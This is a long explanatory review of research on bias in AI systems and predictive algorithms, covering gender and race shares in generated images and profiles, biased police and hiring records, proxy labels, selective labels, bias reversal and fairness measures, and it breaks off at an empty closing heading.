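In *The Digital Mirror*, Leppälampi, Hyrynsalmi and Vanhala (2025) used Finnish labour statistics to compare two other generators, OpenAI's DALL·E 3 and Ideogram. They sorted 85 jobs into five groups by women's share of the workforce. In the spring of 2024, they asked each tool for four pictures per job, and they discarded pictures with no visible face.

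| Women's share of the job in Finland | Women in Ideogram's pictures | Women in DALL·E 3's pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Over 90% | 98.3% | 46.8% |
| 60% to 90% | 64.8% | 8.9% |
| 40% to 60% | 48.4% | 3.2% |
| 10% to 40% | 34.8% | 0.0% |
| Under 10% | 7.6% | 1.8% |

Ideogram fell within the real range in all five groups. DALL·E 3 did so only in the last, the jobs that men dominate, because it drew men so often. Both tools were tested on the same jobs in the same months, so generating pictures does not inevitably produce large male majorities. Leppälampi and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise partly because Ideogram made four varied pictures at once, whereas DALL·E 3 needed repeated requests.

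Ideogram's result is the closest match in any of these audits, but the test was lenient. The ranges are up to 30 points wide, and the researchers pooled all the jobs within each range. If Ideogram had generated only women for half of the balanced jobs and only men for the other half, it would have scored about 50% and passed. Four pictures per job are too few to show how well it matched any particular job.

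### Language models

Language models can also overrepresent women in mostly male jobs. Van der Linden and colleagues collected more than 1.5 million profiles of American workers in 41 jobs from GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium. In 27 cases, a model reversed a job's real gender majority, and in 20 of those it made a mostly male job mostly female. Women are 23% of chefs in the BLS figures, but they made up 59% to 100% of chefs in the four models' profiles. Gemini made 78% of its engineers women, compared with a real share of 15%.

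The models did not lean towards women in every occupation. They over-represented men most in manual jobs such as truck driver, electrician and construction worker, and women most in professional jobs such as engineer, software developer and biologist. They also somewhat over-represented women in jobs women already dominate, such as nursing and childcare. Van der Linden and colleagues think developers' efforts to increase diversity may have overcorrected in some models, which would fit the pattern in professional jobs but not in manual ones.

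Whether the models over-represent women overall depends on how the results are summarised. The simple average across jobs shows a modest excess of women. The paper also estimates the gap for a typical job, in which 36% of workers are women. By that measure, three of the models showed 7 to 11 percentage points too many women and Gemini almost 8 points too few, even though Gemini reversed more male majorities than any other model. When the researchers pooled all four models, the same method gave a shortfall of 6 points. The figures for individual jobs are therefore better evidence.

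Figures for similar jobs show how much systems differ. Programmers and software developers are separate BLS categories, but women's share of each is nearly the same.

| System | Job title | Women in the BLS figures | Women in the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google image search in 2018 (Lam and colleagues) | Computer programmer | 21% | 34% |
| Four versions of Stable Diffusion (Gupta and Brown) | Programmer | 22% | 0% to 3% |
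| GPT-image-1 (Gupta and Brown) | Programmer | 22% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 (van der Linden and colleagues) | Software developer | 20% | 85% |

The near match in the third row is based on 20 pictures, four of them of women, so it could be chance. OpenAI's GPT-image-1 also drew 20 construction workers, all of them men. The six language models that Zheng and colleagues tested also made most of their American chief executives women, so the result in the last row is not limited to Gemini or to one kind of prompt. If all these systems reflected the workforce, they would roughly agree with one another.

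Van der Linden and colleagues report that, on average, the models underrepresented white workers by 31 points and Black workers by 9, and overrepresented Hispanic workers by 17 and Asian workers by 12. The difference in how the BLS and the models label Hispanic workers probably accounts for part of the white shortfall. It is less likely to explain the results for Black workers, who were almost absent from many jobs and common in only a few, such as security guard and bus driver in GPT-4's profiles. It also cannot explain why Mistral overrepresented Asian biologists by 87 points.

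Gemini's racial profiles were, on average, about as varied as the real workforce, although 99.9% of its housekeepers were Hispanic. Their entropy, a measure of variety, averaged 1.26, compared with 1.32 for the BLS figures, on a scale from 0 (everyone belongs to one group) to 2 (four groups have equal shares). But entropy measures only how evenly people are spread across groups, so a job that is 70% white and 30% Black scores the same as one that is 30% white and 70% Black. Gemini could therefore come close to the workforce's entropy while giving many groups the wrong share.

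The same profiles included salaries. In the BLS data for the jobs the researchers could compare, men typically earned $7,592 a year more than women in the same occupation. Three of the four models gave men and women identical typical pay, and the fourth, Gemini, left a gap of $750. So the models exaggerated how far men and women are separated into different jobs while almost eliminating the difference in their pay. A defender could say that the separation into different jobs reflects society, but could not say the same of the nearly equal pay.

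These results describe particular versions of the models. Providers have since withdrawn some of the versions that van der Linden and colleagues tested, so nobody can repeat the audit on them with different wording. Stable Diffusion's results have varied between versions, so one version's results are a poor guide to the next.

### The same share of women, shown differently

If a system's shares did match the BLS figures, a user who counted the people in its outputs would get roughly the right idea of who does each job. The match would rule out some complaints, but it wouldn't show whether it came from the training data or from a manual correction, as may have happened with Google's results for "CEO". Nor would it show that the system portrayed men and women in the same way.

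Kay and colleagues noticed that many of the women in Google's image results for construction workers were sexualised caricatures who almost certainly didn't work in construction, which they called the "sexy construction worker problem". Women are about 4% of construction workers. If half the people in the results were women, an audit that compared only these shares would find a large excess of women, even if every picture of a woman were a sexualised caricature.

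To see how general the problem was, the researchers took up to eight leading images of each sex for every job and had people rate how well adjectives such as "professional" and "provocative" described the person shown. Raters found people more professional, competent and trustworthy when their sex was common in the job, and more inappropriate and provocative when it was rare. The pictures may have differed, or the raters may have judged people more harshly for defying their expectations. The study can't separate these explanations, though the images of construction workers suggest that the pictures were at least part of the cause.

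Ideogram, which came so close to the real numbers of men and women, also portrayed the sexes differently. Leppälampi and colleagues found that 75% of the women in its pictures were smiling, compared with 33% of the men. Some of this difference could reflect the jobs, because workers of both sexes smiled more in occupations that women dominate. But even in those occupations, 82% of women smiled and 50% of men did, although the figure for men comes from only 26 pictures. Signs of ageing appeared on 19% of the women and 45% of the men. When asked for professors and students in various fields, Ideogram showed men as 70% of the professors and women as 55% of the students.

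Official statistics record workers' ages but not how often they smile, so only the age part of the portrayal can be checked against the workforce. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) reports that census data show no systematic age difference between working men and women in the United States. The researchers collected 657,035 images from Google for thousands of occupations and social roles, and people sorted the images into age bands. Women looked younger than men by about a third of an age band on average.

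The comparison with the census is rough, despite the number of images, because figures for age and sex together were available only for five broad industries, not for single occupations. The Google averages also give every job title equal weight, whereas an industry's census figure depends on how many people do each job. Still, in sales, service and production work, women were older than men in every census year examined, while Google's images showed men as older. Labelling error is unlikely to explain the wider pattern, because in photographs of celebrities with public birth dates on the film site IMDb, the women were on average 6.5 years younger than the men. Each of those photographs shows a real person at a real age, and the collection may accurately reflect whom the film industry employs and promotes, but it does not reflect the ages of men and women across the workforce.

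Guilbeault and colleagues then asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, to write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations. They supplied the applicants' names, half female and half male. Within the same occupation, ChatGPT made the women 1.6 years younger than the men on average and gave them almost a year less relevant experience. When the researchers had it grade the résumés, it gave older applicants higher marks, and this advantage was larger for men.

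## When past discrimination distorts the record

The second premise of the reflection claim is that a system's sources match society. Suppose that 10% of the people in each of two groups commit some offence. Police patrol one group heavily and catch 60% of its offenders, but they catch only 30% of the offenders in the other. Their records then show offending rates of 6% and 3%. The output of a model that reproduces those records faithfully will show the first group offending twice as often as the second, even though the true rates are equal.

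The general relationship is

recorded rate = true rate × detection rate.

A twofold gap in the records could come from a twofold gap in offending, a twofold gap in detection or a mixture of the two. Collecting more records of the same kind gives a more precise estimate of their combined effect but doesn't separate them. Testing the model against later arrests won't separate them either, because the same police make those arrests in the same way.

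The records also mislead about individuals. Three arrests would represent about five offences in the heavily patrolled group and about ten in the other. Of the 940 people with clean records in the heavily patrolled group, 40 are offenders (4.3%), compared with 70 of 970 in the other group (7.2%). An employer would therefore be wrong to treat a clean record as equally reassuring in both groups.

This is measurement bias, a systematic gap between what the data record and what people take them to measure. Data can also record a real injustice accurately, which is a different problem.

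Sources can fail to match society under at least five conditions. The record may capture a decision rather than the trait the decision was supposed to track. Officials may watch one group more closely than another. A proxy that is easier to measure may stand in for the outcome of interest. The data may contain outcomes only for people whom somebody selected. The data may also be out of date, which can happen without discrimination.

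### Decisions in place of merit

*A Blot on the Profession*, an editorial in the British Medical Journal (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), describes a program that St George's Hospital Medical School in London used to choose applicants for interview. Dr Franglen, a member of staff, developed it to save work, and the school hoped it would also remove inconsistencies between selectors. He modelled it on how staff chose applicants and adjusted it until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's grades. By 1982 it was doing all the initial selection. The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Women and applicants from racial minorities had a lower chance of an interview, whatever their academic record.

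In December 1986 two senior lecturers, Dr Burke and Dr Collier, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, which found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or race. The school interviewed about a quarter of applicants, so 60 would be roughly one lost interview for every eight it held.

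Lowry and Macpherson noted that the program added no bias of its own and was "merely reflecting that already in the system". This is very close to the reflection claim, but their editorial condemned the result. The first premise held unusually well here, since the outputs did match the source. The source, however, was a set of staff decisions, and matching them was not evidence about who would make a good doctor.

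In *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, Dastin (2018) reported for Reuters on a hiring tool that rated applicants from one to five stars. According to Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*, the company learned of the bias in 2015 and edited the tool to treat terms related to women as neutral. Amazon gave up the tool by early 2017 because it could not be sure the tool wouldn't learn other ways to discriminate.

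### Closer watching

Drug offences are a good test of whether police records match behaviour, because health surveys collect data on drug use from people with and without police contact. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) compared police records in Oakland, California, with estimates of drug use. They combined a national health survey with a synthetic population matching the city's demographics to estimate how many drug users lived in each square of a grid. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly, varying mostly with population density. Drug arrests were concentrated around West Oakland and International Boulevard, two largely non-white and poor areas that had about 200 times as many arrests as the areas outside them.

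Lum and Isaac then ran a published algorithm from PredPol, a company that sells crime-forecasting software, on the police records. For each day of 2011, it picked out the squares with the highest predicted rates of drug crime. If police had followed those predictions, they would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across racial groups. The algorithm used only the type, place and time of past crimes. In the words of the article, such software is "predicting future policing, not future crime". (Police who act on its predictions also produce new records, which is a further problem.)

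The study's weak point is its estimate of true drug use, since national patterns may not hold in Oakland and people don't always take drugs where they live. Lum replied in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession and that most drug use takes place indoors, in homes or at social gatherings. The estimate could be far off and still leave most of a 200-fold gap unexplained. Another objection is that PredPol doesn't forecast drug crime. The Markup (2021) also noted that the study did not use the company's actual predictions. So the study is good evidence about police records and what an algorithm does with them, but not about what PredPol's customers did.

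A randomised trial in Los Angeles appears to be evidence against this. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed arrests in three police divisions where officers received a daily map of 20 small areas to patrol. Each day, either an algorithm or a human analyst, selected at random, chose the areas. The racial make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days.

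The two studies tested different things. The Los Angeles trial compared an algorithm with an analyst, and both could have sent officers to the wrong places. Brantingham and colleagues say their analysis gives no guidance on whether arrests are biased. The algorithm in the trial also forecast burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which victims usually report, whereas police mostly discover drug possession by looking for it. Records that begin with a victim's call should depend less on where officers patrol, although HRDAG notes that communities also differ in how readily they report crime. Brantingham and colleagues agree that there may be reason for pessimism if forecasters switch to arrests or to offences that police can choose whether to pursue.

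### Spending in place of illness

Even an accurate record can mislead if people take it to measure something else. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined commercial software that American health systems use to find patients who need extra care. The study used risk scores, insurance claims and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Without using race, the software predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year, on the reasonable assumption that sicker people cost more.

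The program's cost forecasts were nearly as accurate for Black patients as for white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But at the score that qualified patients automatically for the care programme, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. This was because $1,801 less a year was spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes, including trouble getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. Whatever the mix of causes, a program that predicts spending accurately will underestimate how ill Black patients are.

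To measure the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation relied on how ill patients turned out to be, which no forecaster knows in advance. For a more realistic test, the researchers trained new models to predict different outcomes. In the highest-risk group, 14.1% of patients were Black when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The second model was worse at finding expensive patients, but not dramatically. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model.

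Doctors, who made the final decision for many patients, corrected only a little of this. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that figure 18.3%, and enrolling those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have made it 29.2%.

### Outcomes that nobody observed

A bank never finds out whether the people it turned down would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where a label is the outcome a model learns to predict. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes it as pervasive wherever earlier decisions screen people in or out. The data then cover only accepted borrowers, interviewed applicants or released defendants, who may differ from everyone else in ways the data don't show.

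*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) studied applications to a Fortune 500 firm for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The firm could learn whether an applicant was worth hiring only by interviewing them. Under its existing practice, 9.4% of interviewees were Black or Hispanic. A standard model, which chose the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired, would have reduced that share to 4.2%. A second model gave extra credit to applicants whose prospects were uncertain, because the firm would learn more from interviewing them. It would have raised the share to 24.3%.

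Both models also seemed to choose better than the firm's recruiters. Li and colleagues estimate that the firm would have hired 32% of the standard model's choices and 27% of the exploring model's, compared with 10% of the recruiters'. For applicants who were never interviewed, they inferred the outcome from the results of similar applicants who were. Hiring is also the firm's own decision, so the label has some of the same weakness as the one at St George's. Still, two models using the same firm's records differed almost sixfold in how many Black and Hispanic applicants they chose. The records contained too little about the applicants the firm had tended to pass over to determine either result.

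### An earlier generation

Montana, Nagin and colleagues (2023), in *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement*, used data on 1,057 people who had been children in Chicago in the mid-1990s. They trained models on those born between 1979 and 1988 to predict whether a person would be arrested between the ages of 17 and 24. The models were well calibrated for that generation, but they overpredicted the probability of arrest by as much as 89% for people born in the mid-1990s, who reached adulthood long after crime had begun to fall.

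The simpler of the two main models overpredicted by at least two-thirds in every racial group, so the error was not a disguised racial bias. Lowering all the predictions wouldn't have been enough, because the links between risk factors and arrest had also changed. On average, only 53% of the younger people whom the old models placed in the riskiest quarter were also placed there by models trained on the younger generation. The sample is small and from one city, but the problem is general. Labour statistics also go out of date, as the 2012 figure for women chief executives did.

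### When biased selection helps the group it excluded

Rambachan and Roth (2020) proved in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that, under some conditions, a model trained on the records of people who discriminated will discriminate in the opposite direction. This contradicts the idea, often summed up as "bias in, bias out", that such a model will discriminate in the same direction as they did.

Suppose 300 northerners and 300 southerners with identical résumés apply for a job. Interviews sort each group into 100 weak, 100 middling and 100 strong candidates, whose chances of doing the job well are 30%, 60% and 90%. In both groups, then, 60% would do the job well. The manager hires the middling and strong northerners but, out of prejudice, only the strong southerners.

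The firm now has 200 northerners, of whom 150 do well, and 100 southerners, of whom 90 do well. It trains a model to predict performance from these employees' records, which include their résumés and where they come from but not how they interviewed. The model learns that northerners succeed 75% of the time and southerners 90%. It will therefore rate southerners higher, though they are the group the manager discriminated against. If the manager had treated both groups alike, the model would have rated both at 75%.

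The result depends on what the firm has the model predict. The model could predict whom the manager would hire, as the program at St George's did. Or it could predict who would be hired and do well, in which case everyone the manager rejected counts as a failure.

| What the model predicts | Whose records it uses | Northerners | Southerners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing the job well | People hired | 75% | 90% |
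| Being hired | All applicants | 67% | 33% |
| Being hired and doing well | All applicants | 50% | 30% |
| *True share able to do the job well* | | *60%* | *60%* |

Rambachan and Roth call the first row bias reversal and the next two bias inheritance. In the first row, the manager's prejudice affects only who enters the data. In the other two, everyone is in the data, but the prejudice is part of the label.

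The proof of reversal is short. Let μ be the average performance of people in a group with a given résumé, and let *U* be how far an applicant's interview puts them above or below that average. The manager hires northerners whose expected performance is at least *c*, but southerners only if it is at least *c* + τ, where τ measures the prejudice. For southerners, the model's prediction is then

μ + E[*U* | *U* ≥ *c* + τ − μ],

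which is the group's average plus the average interview advantage of those who cleared the bar. Raising τ removes the least impressive of the people hired, so the average of those who remain can't fall. In the example, μ is 0.6, *c* could be 0.5 and τ could be 0.3, which gives 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9.

The same reasoning applies to police searches, where prejudice adds people to the data instead of keeping them out. Officers who search Black pedestrians on weaker suspicion will find contraband on fewer of them, and a model trained on the search results will rate Black pedestrians as lower risk. Rambachan and Roth illustrated this with records of New York's stop-and-frisk programme from 2008 to 2013, covering more than 350,000 searches. They created artificial datasets by deleting the searches that looked least likely to succeed, with a different cut-off for each race, and hid the officers' stated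 reasons from the model. As the simulated prejudice against Black people grew, fewer of them fell in the riskier half of the model's predictions of who carried contraband. More of them fell in the riskier half when the model instead predicted who would be searched, or who would be both searched and found with contraband. Because Rambachan and Roth simulated the prejudice, the exercise confirms the mechanism but doesn't measure how prejudiced New York's officers were.

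The theorem only compares models trained on more and less prejudiced decisions, so it doesn't guarantee that the group facing prejudice will get higher ratings than everyone else. If southerners' true average were much lower, the model could still rate them below northerners. The model is also inaccurate despite the reversal, since its figure for southerners is 30 points too high, twice the error for northerners. Reversal can also turn favoritism into a disadvantage. If the manager had hired every southerner to help them, the model would have rated southerners at 60%, below northerners.

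Several things can prevent reversal:

- The label may be biased as well. If the manager also recorded a third of the successful southerners as failures, their success rate in the data would fall from 90% to 60%, and the model would prefer northerners.
- The people making the decisions may have no useful information beyond what is in the data. If interviews revealed nothing, 60% of the people hired from each group would do well, however high the bar.
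- The law may forbid the model from using group membership. In the example, a model that saw only résumés would give everybody the same 80%. If other details in the data reveal the group, reversal can return, and in between the effect can go either way.
- The discrimination may take another form. The theorem assumes a decision-maker who reads the evidence correctly but sets a higher bar for one group, and the results may differ if the cause is a stereotype or poorer information about that group.

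The firm that Li and colleagues studied probably fails the second of these tests. It assigned applicants at random to screeners, some stricter than others. If screeners had been spotting talent that the data missed, applicants chosen by strict screeners should have done better later than those chosen by lenient ones, but they did not. Prejudiced screening there would have done little to make the model favour the people who got through. That fits the standard model's low share of Black and Hispanic applicants, though it doesn't prove the cause.

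Knowing that an institution discriminated is not enough to tell which way a model trained on its data is biased. A critic of the model has to show how the discrimination entered the data, and a defender who says the model only learned from real outcomes has to show whose outcomes the data recorded.

### How an auditor could tell

An auditor can begin by asking what event created each label. It was a panel's grade at St George's, a payment at the health system and a police report in Oakland. If the label is somebody's judgement, the auditor can change the name on an application, keep the rest the same and see whether the score changes. The auditor can also compare the people selected with the people who applied, if someone recorded who applied. Lowry and Macpherson pointed out that the percentage of students with non-European surnames shows little unless one knows the percentage among applicants,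 which nobody had collected. St George's looked better than most London medical schools on this measure, with 12% compared with 5% at Westminster.

Uneven detection is harder to find, because the auditor needs a measure of behaviour that doesn't come from the police. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) cites a study that estimated speeding from mobile phone movements and found that the number of tickets varied between neighbourhoods even after adjusting for those estimates.

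If no such measure exists, an auditor can at least test how the conclusions change under different assumptions. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues did this with records of 25,918 people arrested for felonies in a large American county. They simulated offending under a range of possible links between neighbourhood and crime, then checked whether a model should use the fact that an arrest took place in a heavily policed area. This information helps to predict arrests. But if two people are the same age and have equally long arrest records, the one from the heavily policed area may have committed fewer offences, as in the example where three arrests stand for either five offences or ten. If so, adding the neighbourhood makes the model worse at predicting crime, even though its measured accuracy at predicting arrests improves.

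The most direct way to test a proxy is to obtain the real outcome, even if only for some people, and check whether a given score corresponds to the same outcome in each group. In the health software, patients with the same score had similar costs across groups but different levels of illness. Using a synthetic version of the same data, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found a partial remedy for developers who have only the proxy. They trained one model to predict costs from everything available and another to predict costs from current health alone, leaving out past spending and demographic details. The second model found more of the high-need patients, and more Black patients, at every programme size they tried.

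When outcomes are recorded only for selected people, an auditor can work out the range of success rates that the missing outcomes allow. In the hiring example, the firm knows that 90 of the 300 southerners would do well and that 10 would not. The other 200 are unknown, so the share of southerners who would do well is between 30% and 97%. For northerners, it is between 50% and 83%. The ranges overlap, so the records can't establish that either group is better, even though the hired southerners did better than the hired northerners.

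Recent work has made such ranges more useful. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, warn that accuracy figures based only on observed outcomes can mislead regulators, for instance if the people denied bail would not have reoffended. They give a test of whether some possible set of missing outcomes would make an existing algorithm's balance of accuracy and fairness impossible to improve on. If no set would, they can construct a replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. Their method covers particular definitions of accuracy and fairness, and its software is still in development. *Hidden Tails* (2026) deals with the risk of especially bad outcomes and shows which missing cases would narrow the range most for the money spent collecting them.

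Some outcomes can't be collected. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) concerns neurological patients whose treatment determines whether anyone can observe a recovery. It evaluates predictions for the unobserved cases against experts' guesses about what would have happened, which are useful but still judgements. Treating the observed cases as typical is no safer, because a system can learn to accept equally qualified people from each group even though the groups as a whole differ, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) explains.

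To decide between reversal and inheritance, the auditor also needs to know whether the decision-makers had useful information that the data lack. Where an institution assigns cases at random, the auditor can test this well by comparing strict and lenient screeners, as Li and colleagues did. Old data are the easiest condition to check for. The auditor can train a model on earlier years, test it on the most recent ones and see whether its errors are all in the same direction, as they were for Montana and colleagues.

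Finding one condition doesn't rule out the others, and they can work in opposite directions. Suppose police watch Black residents more closely, and judges grant pretrial release only to Black defendants who seem exceptionally safe. Closer watching raises the re-arrest rate in the data, while the judges' strictness lowers it, because the Black defendants who are released are safer than average. If the two effects canceled out, the recorded rate would be right by accident, and it would become wrong as soon as either the police or the judges changed their practices.

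## When the record is accurate but the inequality is unjust

Suppose an operator's figures are complete, current and correctly measured, everyone agrees that they cover the right population, and the system's outputs match them. The reflection claim then depends entirely on its fourth premise, that matching a fact requires no value judgement. Critics reply that if the facts result from injustice, reproducing them is still not value-neutral.

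Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, call this problem historical bias. They say it arises when the past or present state of the world leads a model to produce harmful outcomes, even though the developers measured and sampled the data perfectly. An earlier version of the paper, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, describes it as a mismatch between the world as it is and the values or objectives that a model should encode. In its example, women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies in 2018, and Suresh and Guttag ask whether an image search for "CEO" should show that share. They leave the decision to the people with a stake in it, including those the results might harm, and accept that it may conflict with the data.

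Historical bias, unlike other faults, cannot be fixed with more data or better measurement. Suresh and Guttag imagine a medical researcher whose model misses heart attacks in women because its training data includes too few women. She adds more women's records and the model improves. A colleague's hiring model, trained on human ratings of candidates, gives women lower scores. Adding more women changes nothing because the problem is in the ratings, but he could look for a better measure of ability. The small share of women among chief executives is an example of historical bias, and even a perfect census would show the same share.

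Their main example, word embeddings, is less clear-cut. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent words according to how writers use them, and they place "nurse" close to words for women and "engineer" close to words for men. This may partly reflect the workforce, but writers' habits also shape the text, as they did in the test with Turkish pronouns, so the embeddings may not accurately record who holds those jobs.

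Neither definition mentions injustice, and accurate data can do harm even when no injustice is involved. The reflection claim is harder to defend in the narrower case where the data accurately record an injustice. Identifying such a case takes a moral judgement as well as a statistical one. A defender can fairly point out that the critic is bringing values into the discussion, but a defender who concludes that an unequal share is fit to reproduce has also made a moral judgement.

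### Forecasts that project the past

In *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), the legal scholar Sandra Mayson argues that the problem affects all prediction, not just algorithms. She compares prediction to a mirror held up to the past, because forecasting anything means assuming that past patterns will continue unless somebody intervenes. If police arrested Black people more often than white people in the past, any competent forecast of arrests will predict the same for the future. A judge who estimates risk by instinct also projects the past forward, but less precisely and less openly.

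Some racial gaps in crime data come from faulty records, but Mayson also considers gaps in real rates of offending. She takes no position on whether such gaps exist in the data behind any particular risk score. Where they exist, she attributes them to social conditions rather than innate tendencies. For example, white men commit a disproportionate share of major financial crime because they hold most of the senior jobs in finance. Crimes of poverty vary by race where society has segregated communities and deprived them of resources. An accurate forecast of risk can therefore perpetuate past injustice.

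Mayson thinks that adjusting the forecasts to make the groups' results equal is superficial at best and could make things worse. Equalising false-positive rates would probably require a different threshold for each race. If "high risk" began at a 15% chance of re-arrest for white defendants and at 25% for Black defendants, a person with a 20% chance would be labelled high risk only if he were white. Mayson thinks a tool that gives the same risk two different labels no longer measures risk.

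The adjustment may also fail to help the people it is meant for. Mayson cites a study of young offenders by the criminologist Richard Berk. A program built only for accuracy wrongly forecast re-arrest for 28% of the Black youths whom police did not re-arrest, and for 16% of the white youths whom they did not. When Berk made the program flag the same proportion of each group, those rates fell to 4% for Black youths and 9% for white youths. But it then missed half of the Black youths whom police did re-arrest, compared with 40% of the white youths. Most crime takes place within racial groups, so Black communities would suffer much of the harm from those misses.

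Adjusted forecasts also conceal the inequality. If base rates differ because of poverty or segregation, an unadjusted forecast shows where the difference is, and researchers can use it to look for causes. If a developer removes the difference from the output, the poverty and segregation remain but are harder to see.

Mayson would change the response to the forecast instead. She argues that being high-risk doesn't make someone blameworthy, so a high score can't justify punishment by itself, and officials could treat it as a reason to help. Her main example is a court in Philadelphia where she once volunteered. It serves people leaving federal prison and admits only those with a medium to high risk of violent reoffending. Judges ask participants what they need, and a team helps them find housing, work and treatment or recover a driving licence. Over 11 years, 15% of participants were re-arrested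 or had their release revoked, compared with 35.8% of similar people who did not take part. People who join such a programme may be more determined than those who don't, so the figures don't measure how much the help achieved. Mayson also warns that police schemes meant to combine support with threats have tended to deliver only the threats.

If a high score brings help, a false alarm does little damage compared with a missed case. In the health software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, high scores brought extra care, so the patients who were wronged were those whose scores were too low.

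Mayson's argument supports part of the fourth premise. A court can respond to the same accurate forecast by offering someone a job or by jailing them, so the forecast alone doesn't commit the court to either. But her case against adjustment applies only where there is a risk to measure. An operator who raises the share of women in pictures of imaginary chief executives isn't falsifying a measurement, unless the pictures are meant to be one. Mayson says that different standards may suit algorithms that hand out benefits or burdens directly.

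### Two assumptions about what lies behind the data

People can disagree about whether to match the data even when they agree on every figure in it. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, trace many such disputes to assumptions about traits that nobody can observe. A college might want to admit students with potential, but it sees only their grades and test scores. Let *Y′* be the potential, *Y* the measured score and *Z* the applicant's group. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives the two assumptions in a simple form:

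- "What you see is what you get": *Y′* = *Y*, so the scores show applicants' real potential.
- "We're all equal": *Y′* is independent of *Z*, so potential has the same distribution in every group.

Friedler and colleagues' own versions of these assumptions allow for small errors. If one group's scores average ten points lower, the whole gap is a gap in potential under the first assumption, and none of it is under the second. The truth may lie in between, because a biased test can exaggerate a real difference. The college can't tell from the scores which is right, because it cannot see *Y′*.

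Each assumption supports a different rule. If the scores show real potential, the college can treat similar applicants similarly by giving similar scores similar ratings, although Friedler and colleagues prove that a yes-or-no decision always separates some nearly identical people at the cut-off. If the groups have equal potential, the college avoids discrimination by treating the groups alike as a whole. If the groups actually differ in potential, this second rule disadvantages the group with more potential. A college that picks either rule has therefore made an assumption about people's potential, even if it doesn't say so. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) uses the same two assumptions to classify methods for ranking people and search results.

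Friedler and colleagues give "we're all equal" a second reading, which can apply even when everyone accepts that the record is accurate. On this reading, the groups do differ, but the college should act as if they didn't, because the difference comes from things outside the applicants' control, such as the quality of the local school.

The answer depends on when the college thinks potential should be measured. Potential at admission includes the effects of schooling, whereas potential at birth does not. Friedler and colleagues draw on the economist John Roemer, who held that people should answer for their effort but not for their circumstances, and that societies disagree about the age at which people become responsible for their outcomes. The purpose of the decision matters too. A hospital that needs a surgeon tomorrow has to choose by present skill, however unfair the opportunities to acquire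 it were. A foundation that awards scholarships to 11-year-olds has more reason to consider factors other than present skill.

### Measures that preserve inequality

Engineers can take existing inequality for granted when they choose how to measure a system's fairness. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021), in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, divide fairness measures into "bias preserving" and "bias transforming". The difference is that a program which predicts every recorded outcome correctly will always satisfy a bias-preserving measure but may fail a bias-transforming one.

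Suppose 100 school-leavers from each of two districts apply for apprenticeships. One district has much better schools, so 60 of its applicants have the necessary skills, compared with 30 from the other. A perfect program selects exactly those 90 applicants. It makes no errors in either group, so it passes any test that compares error rates, including the false-positive rates at issue in the COMPAS dispute. It fails a test that requires equal selection rates. To pass that test with the same 90 places, the employer would have to take 45 from each district, turning away 15 people who have the skills and accepting 15 who don't.

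The example shows why error rates can't detect historical bias. It also shows the possible downsides of correcting for that bias, including the rejection of 15 applicants who did nothing wrong. Training the newcomers would reduce these downsides, but the employer would then be selecting for the ability to learn, which is a different target. Calling a measure "bias preserving" also assumes part of what critics have to show, which is that the gap between the districts is unjust. If it were not, a measure that left the gap alone would preserve a difference rather than a bias.

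Wachter and colleagues open with a case from England in 2020, when the pandemic prevented school exams. The regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades so that they matched each school's past results. A strong student at a school with a weak record could therefore receive a lower grade than she deserved. Poorer students and those from ethnic minorities lost marks disproportionately. After protests, the authorities used teachers' predictions instead. Wachter and colleagues say this change repaired a technical fault but did nothing about the unequal schooling behind the earlier results. They also point out that the algorithm would look reliable to anyone who judged it only by how well it reproduced historical trends.

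Their main argument is that European Union law against discrimination aims at substantive equality, meaning it is supposed to change unequal conditions as well as forbid unequal treatment. An organisation that uses a bias-preserving measure for decisions about individuals may therefore have to justify the unequal results. This is an interpretation of one body of law, and it wouldn't oblige a search engine to change its pictures of chief executives. But if this interpretation is right, a European employer can't defend its hiring software merely by showing that it is equally accurate for everyone.

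### The status quo as a baseline

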